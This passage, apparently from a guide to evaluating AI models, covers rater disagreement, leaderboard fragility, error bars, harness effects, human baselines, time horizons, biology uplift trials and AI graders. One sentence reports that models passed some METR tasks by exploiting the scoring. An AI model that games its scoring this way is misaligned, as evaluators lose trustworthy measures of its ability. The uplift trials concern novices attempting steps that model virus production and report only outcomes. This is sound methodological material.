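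Adjudication makes sense when there is a right answer to find, but some disagreements are about values. *HumanAgencyBench* includes tests in which a user asks the assistant to become, for example, their boyfriend or financial adviser, and the assistant loses points if it accepts. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that some people would want it to accept. Two raters could have the same facts and still disagree because one cares more about the user's independence and the other about the user's comfort.

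Kappa and alpha can't show whether raters really disagree or were given vague instructions. To find out, a team can clarify the instructions, supply any missing facts and ask the same people to rate again. If their answers converge, the cause was probably error or ambiguity. If each rater keeps to their first answer and can give a reason for it, the disagreement is probably real.

For questions of value, it is often better to keep the distribution of answers than to reduce it to a majority label. That label is the same for a 6–4 split as for a unanimous ten, so a model trained on it can't learn that four people in ten objected. Keeping the distribution takes more raters, though. If a population splits 60–40, a random sample of five people will have a majority for the minority view about 32% of the time. Someone still has to decide whether an objection from 40% of people is enough to rule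 a reply out, and that decision should be made openly by a named person. It also matters who the raters are, and 29% of the reviewed papers gave no demographic information about them.

### When the labels come from an AI

To save work, a team may show raters an AI's suggested label and ask them to correct it. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with 410 crowd workers, mainly on 200 excerpts from conversations among New Yorkers about vaccines and community support during the pandemic. Five people read each excerpt and chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted on the form.

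At least three of the five raters agreed with GPT-4 on 40% of its labels without suggestions and on 81–87% with them, depending on how the labels appeared. All five agreed with it on 8% without suggestions and on 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Judged by agreement alone, the standard would seem to have improved.

The suggestions also raised the model's scores, although the model itself had not changed. The researchers scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the majority of unassisted raters and 0.79 against the majority of raters who had seen its suggestions as text. The suggestions could also change conclusions about the conversations. For example, the number of excerpts given the label for people who based their decision on data rose from 4 to 19. Raters felt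 more confident with suggestions but were no faster.

The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse, because there was no independent right answer and GPT-4 may sometimes have spotted something that the crowd had missed. Specialists might also resist suggestions better than crowd workers. But a team can't test a model with labels that the model has influenced. If the team needs AI help to cope with the volume, it should at least have people label a random part of the test set without that help.

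Raters may also use AI without telling anyone. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowd-work site, summarise research abstracts. From keystroke records and a program that recognises AI-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The estimate is old and comes from a task that language models do well, so it can't be applied to rating work today. But anyone paid by the item still has an incentive to use a model, and a rater who only clicks on a label leaves less evidence of it than one who writes a summary. If many raters consult the same model, their errors will be correlated, and they will agree closely even when they are wrong.

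A team that needs human judgement should tell raters whether they may use AI, and pay them enough to read the material properly. It can also record keystrokes, with consent, or ask raters to explain a few verdicts in a live call. If a lot depends on a small set of reference answers, it may be worth having raters work in a supervised room.

### What to publish

Readers need to know who the raters were, how the team recruited and paid them, what instructions they saw and how many people rated each item. They also need to know how closely the raters agreed before the team settled any disputes, what rule it used to settle them, which ratings it removed, and whether AI was involved. Most of this fits in a paragraph, and Mei and colleagues provide a sample. Yet only 46% of the papers they reviewed reported agreement between raters, and only 29% mentioned payment.

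Individual ratings are the most useful data to release, because other researchers can then recalculate agreement, try another voting rule or look for groups of raters who differ. Few teams release them. *LongEval* (2023) surveyed 44 papers with human evaluations of long summaries and found that only two had released individual ratings. Detailed information about a small group of raters may identify them, but releasing only broad categories, such as age bands, reduces that risk.

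### Public preference rankings

The best-known public collection of human judgements is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena. A visitor to the website types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Ranking models by the share of votes they win would be unfair to those that happened to face strong opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each model $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that

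$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger one a 73% chance. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The site counts a tie as half a win for each side, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Only differences between strengths matter, so the site fixes one model's score and sets the others relative to that.

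The method assumes that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Real preferences can break this pattern. If voters prefer A for programming and C for poetry, for example, the ranking depends partly on what visitors happen to ask. The method also assumes that the published results are a fair sample of each model's contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the results were not a fair sample. They found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on the site and could choose to publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, a typical chance error of 10 points in each score would make the highest score about 20 points too high. The team entered the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two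 different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

They also object to unequal access to data. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. In their experiment, training a model on more of this data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests. The site officially listed only 47 of 243 public models as retired, but 205 had largely stopped appearing in contests. The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which had entered its own models in the ranking.

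Arena replies that every company may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It notes that the two scores for the identical model were within each other's margin of error. It also says that the simulated gain of 100 points or more from private testing came from numbers the researchers had chosen. The paper is inconsistent about this simulation, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. Arena's own estimate is 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Arena also objects to the training experiment on the grounds that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items judged by a model, not by visitors.

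The operators are right that new votes will gradually correct a score that was high by luck, but those votes will not remove the advantage of choosing the version that visitors like best, which may not be the most accurate or the most useful. The operators think this choice helps companies find their best model. But the version of Llama 4 Maverick that first appeared in the ranking was one Meta had customised to please human voters. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made this clearer. Willison also complained that their first responses to the paper, on social media, ignored the problem of companies hiding their weaker results. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published that September, companies may still test several versions privately. The site marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released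 model, and it keeps a public list of retired models.

Even without selective publication, first place can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one set of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In both, the leading model had lost to a much lower-ranked one. This is a worst case, since the votes were not removed at random, but it shows that the top two models were practically tied. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert raters, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the careful questions probably explain the difference. A wider gap between the top two models would also make a ranking harder to overturn.

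## Calculating the uncertainty of a score and comparing models with people

A small gap between two models' scores can be due to chance even if every reference answer is right, because a test contains only some of the questions its designers could have asked. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from that larger set. Another draw would give the same model a slightly different score. The standard error estimates how much a model's score typically differs from the score it would get on the whole set.

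### The margin of error

If a model gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so here it is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. If testers repeatedly drew new questions from the whole set and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's score on the whole set. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

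The margin of error accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled. The best score on SWE-bench Pro has a margin of just 2.9 points, which doesn't account for the broken tasks that OpenAI found in the benchmark.

The formula also breaks down on small tests and near 0% or 100%. A model that gets 20 out of 20 right has a standard error of zero, as though it could never fail. The health service's model missed 3 of 200 urgent cases, and the formula puts its miss rate between −0.2% and 3.2%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. For independent questions they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which runs between

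$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

This gives a range of 84% to 100% for the perfect score on 20 questions. For the health service, it gives a miss rate of 0.5% to 4.3%, so the model might miss as many as one urgent patient in 23, although it missed only one in 67 on the test.

### Questions that share a source

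Many tests ask several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so five questions on one passage carry less information than five on separate passages. With $m$ questions per passage and a correlation of $\rho$ between results on the same passage, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples. The 500 questions then give as much precision as about 167 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3.5 points to about 6.

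Testers can estimate the effect from their own results. Let $d_c$ be the model's total score on passage $c$ minus the total it would have if every question there earned the test's average score. Miller's clustered standard error then comes to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sum_c d_c^2}}{n}.$$

When answers to questions on the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, the values of $d_c$ lie further from zero and the standard error grows. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. For another reading test, RACE-H, the increase was only about 10%.

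Questions can share a template as well as a passage. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied school mathematics problems made by changing the details in a template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from draw to draw. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, but the ordinary interval stayed about as wide, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

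Corrections that rely on the test's own results need tasks from many sources. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from a single software project, intervals based on resampling whole projects never contained the true score, because one project gives no information about how projects differ. Qiu then used earlier results to estimate $\rho$ and widened the ordinary intervals to match, so that they contained the true score close to the intended 95% of the time. The same correction failed when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

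Repeated attempts at one question also form a cluster. The 2,000 attempts at the 100 Leipzig questions give less information than single attempts at 2,000 different questions would. Testers should average the attempts at each question first, then calculate the standard error from those averages. Extra attempts still reduce noise, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two attempts per question cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from which questions are in the test.

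### Comparing models question by question

Suppose one model scores 80% and another 83% on the same 500 questions. If testers treat the scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} \approx 2.45 \text{ points}.$$

The difference divided by its standard error, called $z$, is then about 1.2. By convention, testers call a difference statistically significant when $z$ exceeds 1.96, so this one looks as if it could easily be due to chance. But the testers also know how both models did on each question.

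| | Second model right | Second model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model right | 388 | 12 | 400 |
| First model wrong | 27 | 73 | 100 |
| Total | 415 | 85 | 500 |

As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) points out, questions on which both models do equally well carry no information about a difference between them. That leaves 39 questions. If $b$ is the number that only the first model got right and $c$ the number that only the second did, the paired standard error is

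$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b = 12$ and $c = 27$, the standard error is 1.24 points and $z$ is about 2.4. The second model's lead is 3 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 5.4. If the models were equally good, the 39 questions would split at least this unevenly about 2.4% of the time.

Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference between two models' scores because the same questions tend to be hard for both, so much of the variation from the choice of questions cancels out. The size of the reduction varies a lot. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) compared models before and after extra training, and its paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones.

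When the models differ on only a few questions, it is better to calculate the chance exactly. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this when there are fewer than 25 such questions. The health service's model missed three urgent patients and the nurses missed five. Suppose no patient was missed by both. If the model and the nurses were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to three would occur 73% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals for small paired or clustered tests. None of these calculations is possible if a developer publishes only the two averages, so developers should release the result for each question.

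Designers can also work out beforehand how many questions they need. If $v$ is the variance of the question-by-question difference between two models, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ takes about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{\delta^2}$$

questions. In the example, $v$ is 0.077, so reliably detecting a 3-point lead would take about 670 questions. Miller gets 969 for a less closely matched pair and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. That is out of reach for many tests that experts write by hand. A test with 100 questions can still be useful, but its owners shouldn't rank models that are 3 points apart.

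### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on its harness (also called a scaffold), the software that passes it the task, gives it tools, manages its memory and determines when the run ends. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goal the player has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another. It published both results on the same day in September 2026.

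Under the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for the model, which preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. It was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings, but the gap was nearly as large when both harnesses used the maximum setting (62.7% against 98.6%).

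OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet many reports of the new result compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site's own coverage made this mistake. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over 7.8%.

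Harnesses don't always matter this much. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists many large effects, such as Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with one harness and 55.4% with another, and contrasts them with the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers present as progress. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared changing the harness with running the same one again, and found that on a set of hard tasks, both changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Some pairings of model and harness made a real difference, though which harness did better depended on the model.

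*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. If between 30% and 70% of runs succeeded, that 0.3% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5 points between the scaffolds' average scores. This is much smaller than the jump on ARC-AGI-3 but about as large as many claimed advances. The scaffold had more effect on token use, and one model used twice as many tokens (words or pieces of words) per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

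The scaffold's effect on model rankings also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the lower figure's uncertainty range is almost 0 to 0.58.

A team that changes its test software should run the same models on the same tasks under both versions. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, did this with five models when it switched software. A paired comparison across tasks showed that two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under the old software.

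Anyone publishing a score should report the harness and its version, the tools, the limits on time and tokens, the reasoning setting and the number of attempts. Comparisons between models are fairer when they all use the same simple harness. The health service has a different purpose, so it should test the model inside the software that will handle patients' messages.

### Building a human baseline

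A human baseline shows how well people do on the same test as the model. Its designers should first decide which people to compare the model with. ARC Prize wanted to compare AI with ordinary people, so it tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The health service needs to test the nurses who normally answer messages at night, because a comparison with medical students would not inform its decision.

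The precision of an average score depends on the number of people as well as the number of answers. Suppose ten nurses each answer 40 different messages. Some nurses are more cautious than others, so each nurse's answers form a cluster. Even if the correlation between answers from the same nurse is 0.05, the variance of the average grows by a factor of $1 + 39 \times 0.05$, or nearly 3, and the 400 answers are worth about 136 independent ones. Twenty nurses answering 20 messages each would give a more precise average from the same number of answers.

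People also need enough time and a reason to try. ARC Prize paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game completed. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed that level. With the harness that used OpenAI's features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels. People might have used fewer actions if the bonus had rewarded that rather than just finishing. But the median excludes people who failed the level, which probably makes the baseline harder to beat.

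People and models should have the same instructions and comparable tools, or the test's designers should state the differences. ARC Prize's human participants had no scratch pad and could not run code. In a further test, GPT-6 Astra had both abilities, and ARC Prize rightly describes that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The same graders should also score both sets of answers by the same rules, without knowing which answers came from people.

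"Human performance" could mean the performance of a typical person, the best person or a whole group. If each of ten people has a 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 89%. A model that solves 60% of such problems in one attempt does far better than a typical member of the group but worse than the group.

### Time horizons

METR uses human baselines to express a model's ability as a length of time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human professionals take, that the model can complete on its own half the time. In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. That figure is the time a person would need, and the model may finish the same task much faster.

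To calculate a horizon, METR runs a model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the time a person needs for a task and $h$ is the horizon, the curve has the form

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is 50%.

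To measure $t$, METR asks people to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours give four hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the results probably overestimate an expert's time, because the people tested have less background knowledge than someone who does such work every day.

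METR has few measured human times for long tasks. In January 2026 its set of 228 tasks included 31 that take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of these and relied on estimates for the other 26. Long tasks matter most for measuring the strongest models, because those models complete nearly all the short ones. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and even that may be too narrow, because METR calculates it by resampling tasks and runs, which doesn't allow for errors in the estimated human times. If the estimates for long tasks are systematically too high, the horizons of strong models will be too high as well.

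The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. When METR revised its set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Models could easily pass some of the revised or removed tasks by exploiting the scoring, and such exploits can also inflate a horizon. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found evidence that horizons can differ by a large factor between kinds of task and between comparison groups of people. A five-hour horizon in programming therefore doesn't imply a five-hour horizon in accountancy.

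### Trials of people with and without AI

A model that outperforms experts on written questions may still be of little help to a beginner. A researcher recalls in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but that nobody knew whether it would help a novice in a laboratory. An uplift trial tests this by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI and comparing their results.

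*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 novices. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of this kind, warns that a control group may use AI through search engines or after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, on the devices they supplied. Four people in the control group still reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

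The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed an important effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. At the actual rate without AI, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

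The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended regularly, but that is weaker evidence because access to AI could have affected who kept coming.

After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success by a quarter, made no difference or more than doubled it. A much larger average effect is unlikely, but AI might help more on one critical step, or help people more if they were better trained to use it. Participants had only four hours of this training, and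 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that "no significant difference" is not good evidence of safety. They want researchers to state in advance how large an effect would be worrying, such as a fivefold increase in success, and then test whether the data rule it out. In Hong's trial, the data on a typical task seem to rule out a fivefold increase for the models tested. But a ratio is an awkward measure here. More than half the people without AI grew cells, so even perfect results with AI would not have doubled the success rate. If nobody in a control group of 76 succeeds, the ratio is infinite, although the true success rate could be nearly 5%. Researchers should publish both success rates beside the ratio.

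*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such studies should describe how AI changes people's work rather than aim for a single statistical verdict. Description can add important detail that the main outcome does not show. For example, Hong and colleagues found that a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of 22 intermediate steps. But a regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release still needs an estimate of the effect's size and uncertainty.

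AI helped novices much more in a trial run entirely on computers. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone often did better than novices using AI, so the novices were not using them to full effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the AI alone in every uplift trial, partly to reveal whether people are just passing on its answers. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the instructions by hand, and both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

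The models in Hong's trial dated from mid-2025, and participants got GPT-5 only in the trial's last few weeks. No randomised laboratory trial with newer models seems to have appeared by October 2026. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies to novices using models that are now more than a year old.

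## Using an AI grader and checking it against people

Suppose the health service also wants to know how often the model's replies tell patients plainly what to do next. Nurses would have to read thousands of replies to get a precise figure, so the service has a second language model grade them. This AI grader receives a rubric, the patient's message and the reply, and returns a pass or a fail. It is fast and cheap, but it makes errors, and the service has to measure them before relying on the pass rate.

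The team writes the rubric much as it would for human raters, then tries it on a development set of replies that nurses have already labelled. It can use these replies to revise the rubric as often as it likes, but it needs others to measure the grader's accuracy. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that a grader tuned on a set of labelled items will fit those items too well, so its measured error will be too small. Even glancing at a few disagreements and adjusting the prompt has this effect.

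Once the rubric is fixed, nurses label a fresh random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts. Labelling only the replies that looked doubtful would give little information about the rest. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition in a comparison and treats 15 as the bare minimum.

### Comparing the grader with people

Suppose the nurses label 500 replies.

| | Nurses: pass | Nurses: fail | Total |
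|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 370 | 40 | 410 |
| Grader: fail | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 380 | 120 | 500 |

The grader agreed with the nurses on 90% of replies, with a kappa of 0.70. But it passed 40 of the 120 replies that the nurses failed, so a service relying on it to find unclear replies would miss a third of them. The team should report both the grader's sensitivity, the share of good replies that it passes (97.4%), and its specificity, the share of bad replies that it fails (66.7%). It should also break the errors down by rubric criterion and type of reply, since a grader that does well on short replies may do badly on long ones.

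Sturgeon and colleagues checked the AI grader for HumanAgencyBench, OpenAI's o3, against 468 crowd workers, who gave 900 replies about 5.2 ratings each. o3 agreed with the mean human score more closely than one worker agreed with the mean of the others (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.583, compared with 0.320).

This shows that o3 is consistent with a crowd, but not that o3 is right, because the average keeps any mistake that most raters make. If most of the workers don't notice that a reply has given a statistics student the whole method, a grader that also misses this will match the average better than a statistics teacher who notices it. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that crowd workers don't provide ground truth, and they suggest recruiting professional educators for the rubric on learning. When they read some of the disagreements themselves, they tended to side with o3. That is some evidence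 that o3 applied the rubric as they intended, though a blind review by experts would be stronger evidence.

Agreement between AI graders is even weaker evidence, because models trained on similar data may judge in similar ways. Alpha between pairs of the four AI models that graded HumanAgencyBench ranged from 0.718 to 0.797, higher than between o3 and people. Agreement also varied by task. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, alpha was 0.927 on whether an assistant leaves important decisions to the user and 0.627 on whether it encourages learning, so checking a grader on one rubric doesn't show that it's reliable on another.

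### Position, length and self-preference

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) recounts three biases in AI graders that Lianmin Zheng and colleagues described in 2023. Graders favoured answers in certain positions in the prompt (position bias), longer answers (length bias) and their own outputs (self-preference). A team should test for all three, because the results differ a lot between graders.

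To test for position bias, a team shows the grader each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and counts how often it picks a different answer. Graders also sometimes change their verdict when given the same prompt again, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract the rate at which this happens. If a grader changes 12% of its verdicts after a swap and 3% after a repetition, the order accounts for changes in about 9% of verdicts.

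Lukassen and colleagues found that language models from 2026 hardly ever change their verdict when the answers swap places. Older models can do so much more often. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested graders from four older families of open-weight models, and 55.4% of verdicts reversed after a swap. A grader that chose at random would reverse only about half. Position bias has also reappeared in a new kind of grader, the typed decision model, which gives a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, but all eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested changed verdicts after a swap. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone also cut the accuracy of a typical one from 99% to 42%.

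A team can cancel position bias by having the grader compare each pair of answers in both orders and counting the pair as a tie if the verdict changes. This doubles the number of grader calls and loses information, since more than half of the comparisons in Awuni's experiment would become ties.

Testing for length bias means padding one answer with text that adds nothing, then again comparing the changes in the grader's verdicts with those seen when the unchanged prompt is repeated. Lukassen and colleagues pad the better answer in some prompts and the worse one in others, because a grader may reward length or penalize it. A grader that rewards length will make mistakes when the worse answer is padded, and one that penalizes length will make them when the better answer is padded. Padding can also make an answer worse, so people should confirm that the better answer is still better afterward.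 *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures bias only on items that the grader judged correctly before the change, which keeps ordinary mistakes out of the count.

The team should also check how often choosing by length alone would pick the answer that people preferred. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight graders on a benchmark whose designers had made the superficially better answer the worse one. The graders matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the answers, although their median accuracy on the benchmark's easy questions was 89%. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. When length predicts the human label this well, a grader can score very well or very badly based on length alone, without judging the content.

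Self-preference is harder to measure, because a grader's own answers may really be better than the others. Awuni and colleagues studied a related bias, preference for answers from the grader's own model family, by comparing how different graders judged the same answers. In comparisons with other families' answers, Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the support from the Qwen grader and an average of 54.4% from the other three graders, a gap of 7.6 points. Comparing the Qwen grader's support for Qwen's answers with its support for other families' answers gives a gap of 16 points, which overstates the bias because Qwen's answers were also the strongest. For Yi, whose answers were the weakest, comparing support within one grader shows almost no bias, while comparing across graders again shows a gap of 7.6 points.

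The average gap across the four families was 6.7 points. Familiarity may explain part of it, since text from a grader's own family was easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The graders are older models, so the gap may be a different size for current ones. A team can avoid the problem by choosing a grader unrelated to any model in the test. If the test covers every major family, the team can use several graders and repeat Awuni's comparison.

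### Correcting the pass rate

Even a well-tested grader will usually pass too many or too few outputs. Suppose the health service runs its grader on 10,000 more replies and the grader passes 82% of them. The service can use the 500 labelled replies to correct this figure.

Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and let $f$ be the grader's verdict on a reply and $y$ the nurses'. For any set of replies, the nurses' average equals the grader's average plus the average of $y - f$. The service knows the grader's average on $N$ replies and can estimate the average difference from the $n$ replies that the nurses labelled:

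$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j).$$

This is the simple form of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. In the labelled sample, $y - f$ is −1 for the 40 replies the grader wrongly passed, 1 for the 10 it wrongly failed, and 0 for the rest. The average is −30/500, or −6 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 76%.

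The standard error combines the uncertainty in the two averages. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for the case where the labelled replies are separate from the others. With the figures here it comes to

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.10 - 0.06^2}{500}} \approx 0.0144,$$

where 0.10 is the share of labelled replies on which the grader and the nurses disagreed. The nurses' 500 labels alone would also give 76%, but with a standard error of 1.9 points instead of 1.4. To reach 1.4 points without the grader, the nurses would have to label about 880 replies, so the grader's 10,000 verdicts are worth about 380 human labels.

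Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term, so grading another 100,000 replies would lower the standard error only from 1.44 to about 1.39 points. The service would gain more from extra labels or a more accurate grader.

With a poor grader, the simple form can be less precise than the human labels alone. If the grader had wrongly passed 60 of the 500 replies and wrongly failed another 60, the standard error would be about 2.2 points. A refinement called PPI++ avoids most of this loss by giving the grader's verdicts a weight $\lambda$, which it estimates from the data:

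$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{labelled}}).$$

A weight of 1 gives the simple form and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. With the best weight, $n$ labels are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2(1 - n/T)}$$

human labels, where $T$ is the total number of replies and $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the nurses'. In the example $\rho^2$ is about 0.51, so the 500 labels are worth about 970. Arawjo suggests using a grader only if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth about one and a half, and abandoning or improving it if $\rho^2$ is below 0.2.

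Many researchers skip the correction when the grader agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems with biased graders and ran ordinary significance tests on the raw verdicts. These tests should find a false difference 5% of the time. On pass-or-fail verdicts they did so about 37% of the time at a kappa of 0.81, and on rating scales the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a consistent grader adds little random noise, so the tests can detect even a small bias towards one system's style. Perfect agreement on a small sample isn't enough either, because with no disagreements in 30 labels, the Wilson interval for the grader's error rate still reaches 11%.

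Every version of PPI estimates the rate the nurses would have found if they had graded all the replies, so any mistake the nurses share remains in the estimate.

### When to label again

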